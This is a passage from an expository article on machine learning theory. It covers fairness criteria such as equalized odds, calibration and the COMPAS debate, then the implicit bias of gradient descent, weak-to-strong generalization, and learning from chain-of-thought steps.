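The two situations can produce identical data. Let A (the group) and Y (repayment) each be +1 or −1. In the first situation, let the chance of repayment be 1/(1 + e^(−2A)), or 88% in one group and 12% in the other, and let the record X be Y plus random noise from a standard normal distribution. The most accurate score is then A + X, and someone with a score of r repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)). In the second situation, let wealth W have the same distribution in each group as A + X had, and let people repay with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2W)). Groups,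 outcomes and most accurate scores then have the same joint distribution in both situations, so any test that uses only these three gives the same result. Hardt and colleagues concluded that their criterion cannot prove fairness or unfairness. They proposed it as a way to find possible problems for people who know the field to investigate.

Error rates also depend on people whose cases are clear-cut. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* lists this among the current objections to equalizing error rates. If 100 hopeless applicants joined group 2 in the lending example and the lender rejected them all, its false positive rate for that group would fall from 20% to 12%, even though it would have treated the original applicants the same.

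### Conflicts with other criteria

In the lending example, equalized odds left different repayment rates among the people approved. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an equation that shows why:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

Here FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, p is the share of the group who would repay, and PPV is the share of approved applicants who would repay. In group 2, p is 25%. If TPR and PPV are both 80%, FPR must be 6.7%, so the lender could approve only 10 of the group's 150 non-repayers. Non-repayers in group 1 would then be three times as likely to get a loan as those in group 2.

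Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. A score is calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the people in either group with a score of 0.7 repay. They considered calibrated scores that also give repayers the same average score, s, in both groups, and non-repayers the same average score, u. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to its number of repayers, so in the example 100s + 100u = 100 and 50s + 150u = 50. The only solution is s = 1 and u = 0, which is perfect prediction. In general, a score can be calibrated and have both averages equal across groups only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of repayers. It can approximately meet these three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the shares are nearly equal.

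The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because 51% of black and 39% of white defendants in the data, from Broward County, Florida, reoffended. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose ratings are equally accurate for both must have different error rates for them. Chouldechova suggested that it may sometimes be better to use different cutoffs for the two groups and give up equal accuracy of the ratings. Keeping the ratings equally accurate while equalizing false positive rates would have meant failing to rate as high-risk about 70% of the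 black defendants who reoffended.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one criterion over another, but Hardt and colleagues argued that equal repayment rates across groups for people with the same score do not protect against discrimination. They took equal rates as a sign that the score makes full use of group membership, because it already includes everything that membership adds to the prediction.

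Any criterion that uses outcomes depends on how they were recorded. COMPAS data show who was arrested again, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cited FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the true error rates may differ between groups even when the recorded rates are equal. Hardt and colleagues accepted that outcome data can be biased and advised checking the data separately in each field, but their method can't correct the bias.

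### When repair after training fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017), which Srebro co-wrote, gives an example in which the repair does no better than chance, although a good fair classifier exists.

Half of the applicants repay. Their group matches the outcome 95% of the time, and one other feature matches it 90% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses the group alone, because when the two disagree the group is more often right. But everyone in a group then gets the same decision, so the only way to satisfy equalized odds is to ignore that decision, which leaves an error of 50%. A classifier that used only the other feature would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 10%. The 2016 proof still holds because it started from true probabilities, whereas the yes-or-no classifier has discarded the information in the second feature.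 Scores can fail in the same way if training allows only a limited class of predictors, such as those that use a single feature.

Woodworth and colleagues therefore put the fairness requirement into training. Their procedure uses half of the data to find the most accurate classifier whose error rates are nearly equal between groups, and the other half to repair what difference remains. To come within ε of the best fair classifier's error, with rates that differ by at most α, it needs about

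(V/ε² + 1/α²) / P

examples, where V measures the variety of rules the program considers and P is the frequency of the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the lending example that combination is repayers in group 2, who are one in eight of all applicants. Without the second step, the remaining difference between groups can grow with V.

The first step is too slow to compute for almost any interesting class of rules. Switching to the hinge loss, which made training easy for support vector machines, does not help. Under a standard assumption about hard problems, finding a nearly fair classifier that does almost as well as the best fair linear one takes exponential time in the worst case. Woodworth and colleagues' way out was a weaker criterion, equalized correlations, which requires that a score R satisfy

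cov(R, A) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A).

The score may then be correlated with the group only to the extent explained by each one's correlation with the outcome. For linear predictors, this adds one linear equation to the training problem, which stays convex. With squared error, training first and correcting the predictor afterwards is again optimal. However, error rates may still differ between groups.

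In practice the original repair has done better than these examples suggest. In a large comparison, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six data sets, mostly from the US census, with and without fairness methods built in. Taking the most accurate model and setting thresholds by group matched or beat every other method they tested at each level of fairness. They suggested that the best models' scores are probably close to the true probabilities on tabular data of this kind. They did not test images or text, and Hardt had a stake in the result because he co-invented the method.

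### The criterion in use

US lenders, the paper's main example, would have trouble using the repair. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people who work on or around fair lending. Lenders said they check each model input and remove protected characteristics, such as race, and close proxies for them. Setting a separate threshold for each race would bring back the information these checks remove. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that adding race and gender to a risk model could correct estimates that were wrong for some groups but would violate fair lending law.

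Lenders can still compare outcomes between groups without using race in decisions. Many of those interviewed tested their riskiest models for disparate impact, meaning harm to a group from a rule that does not mention that group. The legal pressure to run such tests has weakened. Black and colleagues note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit, although courts have consistently found that the underlying law prohibits disparate impact.

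Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, considers equal error rates a meaningful measure but would use them only to detect problems, never to constrain a classifier. He objects more broadly that comparing groups leaves out whether a system should exist. Equal error rates in COMPAS would not settle whether courts may detain people for crimes they have not committed. He also argues that some automated hiring tools may be little better than random number generators, and a tool that picked applicants at random would satisfy equalized odds.

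## Why trained models generalize

In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) reported that making a neural network larger can improve its predictions on new examples even after it is large enough to classify every training example correctly. They trained networks with a single layer of hidden units, the intermediate values between input and output, on handwritten digits and small photographs. For the digits, 32 hidden units were enough to classify all 50,000 training images correctly. The error on new images kept falling as the network grew beyond that size, and it did not rise even when the network had more weights than there were training images. By the usual reasoning of learning theory, the extra units should have made predictions on new images worse, because a larger network can represent more rules and so should need more examples to predict well.

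To test whether larger networks did better only because they came closer to the true rule, the three researchers relabelled a smaller set of images with the answers of a small network, so that a small network could be exactly right. Larger networks still did better. The researchers then changed 5% of the labels at random, which gave large networks errors to memorise, and again found no significant overfitting.

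Most weight settings that fit the training images would predict badly on new images, yet training repeatedly produced settings that predict well, without any explicit regularization. Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that the training method itself favoured simple solutions.

### Implicit bias

A training algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which here is always a multiple of (1, 2). If it starts from (0, 0), it can only reach points of the form (s, 2s), and it stops at (1, 2). This is the solution closest to the origin, although the objective includes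 no penalty on large weights.

The result depends on the algorithm and its starting point. A method that adjusts one weight at a time, beginning with w₁, stops at (5, 0). Gradient descent from (3, 0) stops at (3.4, 0.8).

Neyshabur and colleagues suspected a similar preference for small weights in deep networks, by analogy with Srebro's earlier work on film ratings. If the hidden units only pass on weighted sums of their inputs, a network with one hidden layer multiplies two matrices, as the factor model does. The number of hidden units limits the rank of the product, and the sum of the squared weights limits its trace norm.

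They also worked out what a penalty on squared weights does in a network whose hidden units output max(0, ⟨u, x⟩). Doubling a unit's incoming weights u and halving its outgoing weight v doesn't change the predictions, so minimizing the penalty selects the scaling with the smallest sum of squares. With ‖u‖ = 4 and v = 1, half the sum of squares is 8.5, but rescaling both to 2 reduces it to 4, which is ‖u‖ · |v|. The penalty therefore limits the sum of ‖u‖ · |v| over the hidden units, but not their number.

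### Logistic regression and the widest margin

Classifiers are usually trained on a loss that never reaches zero. In logistic regression, the loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−y⟨w, x⟩)), where y is the label and ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted total, as for support vector machines. If some w classifies every training example correctly, making w longer always reduces the loss. The weights therefore grow forever during gradient descent, and there is no shortest solution for it to find. But the classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of w.

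Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, a paper Srebro co-wrote, identified that direction. For any starting point and any small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + a remainder that grows much more slowly,

where ŵ is the shortest w for which y⟨w, x⟩ is at least 1 on every training example. This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. It is also what a support vector machine finds on such data when its penalty on the weights is very small. Gradient descent reaches it with no penalty at all.

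The loss shrinks exponentially as y⟨w, x⟩ grows, so an example where this value is 5 affects the weights about 148 times as much as one where it is 10. As training goes on, only the examples nearest the boundary have much effect, and the boundary moves away from them.

Convergence is very slow. For almost every data set, the distance to the best direction shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. The training loss falls about a thousandfold over those steps. The slow convergence helps explain why practitioners gain from training long after the training error has reached zero. The loss on held-out data may rise even as the share of correct answers improves, because larger weights increase the model's confidence in its remaining wrong answers.

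The theorem covers linear classifiers and, for deep networks, only the training of a single layer under restrictive conditions. Soudry and colleagues also stressed that the bias is specific to gradient descent. Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias.

### The matrix factorization conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues looked for the bias in a model closer to a deep network. They tried to recover a symmetric matrix X = UU′ from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries of X. The simplest measurement is a single entry.

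In one experiment, they tried to recover a symmetric 50×50 matrix of rank two, which has 1,275 separate entries, from 300 random measurements. Gradient descent on the entries of X fitted the measurements but recovered the matrix badly. Gradient descent on U, started near zero and with small steps, recovered it well, even though U had all 50 columns and so did not limit the rank of X. Its solutions had a trace norm close to the lowest possible.

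Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training finds the matrix with the smallest trace norm of all those that fit the measurements. The conjecture applies in the limit where a full-rank starting matrix shrinks towards zero and the steps become infinitesimally small, and it assumes that training settles on a matrix that fits every measurement. They proved it for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that AB = BA for every pair. The measurement matrices for known entries in the same row of a ratings table generally do not commute.

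Arora and colleagues (2019) gave evidence against the conjecture in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. They compared gradient descent's solution with the minimum trace norm solution on matrices with varying numbers of known entries. The two agreed when many entries were known, but in that case the solution with the lowest trace norm also has the lowest rank. When few entries were known, gradient descent found a solution with a lower rank but a higher trace norm.

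Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, gave a case in which every norm of the learned matrix grows without limit. The task is to complete a 2×2 matrix with 1 in the top right and bottom left corners, 0 in the bottom right, and an unknown x in the top left. Its trace norm is √(x² + 4), which is lowest at x = 0. If the factored matrix starts with a positive determinant, gradient descent with tiny steps keeps the determinant positive, so the product of the top left and bottom right entries stays larger than the product of the other two, which approaches 1. Since the bottom right entry approaches 0, x must grow towards infinity. Meanwhile, the matrix gets closer to rank one, relative to its size.

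Training never converges in this example, so strictly speaking the conjecture does not cover it. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gave a counterexample that meets the conditions, a 4×4 symmetric matrix with six known entries, each either 1 or 100. A rank-two matrix fits these entries with the smallest possible trace norm, 400, but gradient descent converges to a rank-one matrix with a trace norm of 20,002.

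The conjecture is therefore false as stated. The experiments still support Srebro's broader claim that the training method selects simple solutions, but in matrix factorization, low rank describes these solutions better than low trace norm does.

### Students that beat their teachers

Implicit bias can also correct errors in the training labels. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems were available to test, so they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and trained a stronger model on its labels. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model did considerably better than its supervisor, though not as well as GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization.

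One possible explanation is that GPT-4 already had the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and the weak labels only brought it out. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, a paper Srebro co-wrote, showed that the effect does not require any such knowledge. Their teacher and student are both random feature networks, which compute

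f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ wᵢ · max(0, ⟨uᵢ, x⟩), summed over m units.

The bottom weights uᵢ are random, and training changes only the top weights wᵢ. The teacher has few units and trains on unlimited, correctly labeled data, so its errors come only from its small size. The student has many more units but trains only on the teacher's outputs. Its top weights start at zero and follow the gradient. If it trained forever, it would copy the teacher, including its mistakes, so training has to stop early.

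Stopping early helps because gradient descent learns some patterns much faster than others. After time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in the teacher's answers, where ψ is large for simple patterns and small for complicated ones. If the true function is simple, the student learns it quickly. The teacher's mistakes, which come from its small random set of units, are spread over many complicated patterns that the student learns slowly.

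Suppose the true function is a single pattern with a mean square of 1, and the teacher's mean squared error is 0.1. Since the teacher is the best fit its units allow, its answers must be 0.9 times the true function plus mistakes with a mean square of 0.09. The missing tenth of the true function contributes 0.01 to the teacher's error, and the mistakes contribute the other 0.09. Let ψ be 1 for the true function and 0.01 for the mistakes. At t = 10, the student has learned almost all of the teacher's true-function part and about a tenth of the mistakes, so its error is 0.011. By t = 1,000, it has learned the mistakes too, and its error has risen to the teacher's 0.1.

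Medvedev and colleagues proved that in networks of this kind, the student's error can be as low as the teacher's error to the power 1.49, up to logarithmic factors. In a simpler version with linear units, it can be as low as the square of the teacher's error. Ignoring constants, if the teacher's error were 0.01, the student's error could be as low as about 0.001 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

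They also proved a limit on how much the student can improve on the teacher. If a student starts from zero and follows the gradient, the mean square of its answers never exceeds that of the teacher's, which is 1 − L for a teacher with error L. The student's error is therefore at least (1 − √(1 − L))². For a very weak teacher, with an error of 0.9, this minimum is 0.47, however many units the student has. The student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. Medvedev and colleagues showed that this limit holds for arbitrary teacher and student features, including student features from earlier training, and for a broad class of learning rules.

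The model is highly simplified. Neither network learns its own features, the teacher has unlimited correct data, and the loss is squared error. The choice of loss matters for the limit, because a student that has learned only a hundredth of the true function has a squared error of 0.98 but still gets every sign right, which is all that classification requires. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) studied a classification model in which the teacher's labels become almost random guesses, and found conditions under which the student still succeeds.

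Other results support the mechanism. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, raised the exponent from 1.49 to 2, the best possible, for an infinitely wide student and a target of a single degree of complexity. Their proof assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which their simulations support. For targets that mix simple and complicated parts, the gain can be smaller because the parts need different stopping times. They thank Srebro for suggesting the topic. Oh et al. (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied networks that learn features and found that, with plenty of data, the gain appears early in training and further training can undo it.

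The gain can also occur without early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) used the same random feature model but trained the student to the end. Limiting the number of units and teacher-labelled examples was enough to produce the gain.

### Learning from intermediate steps

Srebro has also recently studied how much a learner gains from seeing how a teacher reached an answer. Language models often write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. For instance, to determine whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, a model can write after each bit whether the count so far is odd (1) or even (0). For 1, 0, 1, 1 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last digit is the answer.

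In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) modelled chain-of-thought generation as one fixed rule that takes the text so far and produces the next token, a unit of text such as a digit or a word. The model applies the rule T times, adding each new token to the text, and the last token is the answer. They compared training on whole chains with training on only questions and final answers, and judged both by whether the final answer is right.

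If the rule comes from a list of N candidates, sample complexity does not depend on the number of steps. N rules can turn questions into answers in at most N ways, so the number of examples needed grows only with ln N, as it did for the spam filter, whether or not the examples include the steps.

For infinite classes of rules, the size of the class is replaced by its VC dimension, D, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A learner that sees only final answers can need about D · T examples, and for some classes no method can do better. About D · log T examples are enough if the learner also sees the steps. If D is 10 and T is 1,000, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Each visible chain gives the learner T examples of the same rule. When the steps are hidden, a single question could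 have led to any of up to 2^T intermediate texts, and the learner has to allow for all of them.

The difference in computation is even larger. When the steps are visible, finding a rule that fits the chains is no harder than finding one that fits single steps. Joshi and colleagues studied this for linear thresholds, rules that compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a cutoff. Linear programming can fit these rules quickly when the steps are visible. No algorithm can learn them in polynomial time from final answers alone, under a standard assumption that would follow from the security of RSA encryption. It is less certain that seeing the steps reduces the number of examples needed for these rules. About d² examples are enough without the steps, but it is not known whether that many are necessary.

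They also built a class of rules that can carry out any program. Each token records one step of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The number of examples needed depends on the program's length, not its running time, and training on visible steps takes polynomial time. To take its next step, the rule has to find the symbol it last wrote at the current place on the tape, and the token recording that symbol may be far back in the text. Attention, the part of a language model that looks up earlier tokens, can do this.

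The theory assumes that every training chain comes from a single rule in the class and contains no mistakes. Other researchers have used the framework. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) examines how the number of examples needed depends on T, and *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) examines how T affects the number of mistakes a learner makes when examples arrive one at a time. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which one wrong token anywhere in the chain counts as failure.

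*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), which Srebro co-wrote, considers questions that have more than one correct answer. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and then has to answer new questions, where any correct answer will do. The usual approach of making the demonstrated answers as probable as possible can fail, because the demonstrator's way of choosing among correct answers may be too complicated to learn. The paper assumes only that the definition of a correct answer comes from a limited list of possible definitions, and gives a method that does nearly as well as the demonstrator. The number of examples the method needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

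Writing out steps also takes time whenever the model answers a question. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn with the steps and then do without them. They proved that this can work for a version of the odd-or-even problem in which only some of the bits count and the learner doesn't know which. This problem is computationally hard to learn from answers alone. A simplified one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned it from the full steps and kept giving the right answer as training removed them one at a time, until it computed the answer directly. Srebro and his co-authors connect this to what they call positive distribution shift, in which training on data other than the data of interest makes a hard problem easy.

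In experiments, they trained transformers to track a counter that wraps round, like the hours on a clock, over up to 25 steps. Wide, shallow networks learned to skip steps more reliably than narrow, deep ones of the same size, which suggests that the networks found shortcuts rather than simply carrying out one step per layer. But as the networks wrote fewer steps, they became less accurate on inputs drawn differently from the training data.
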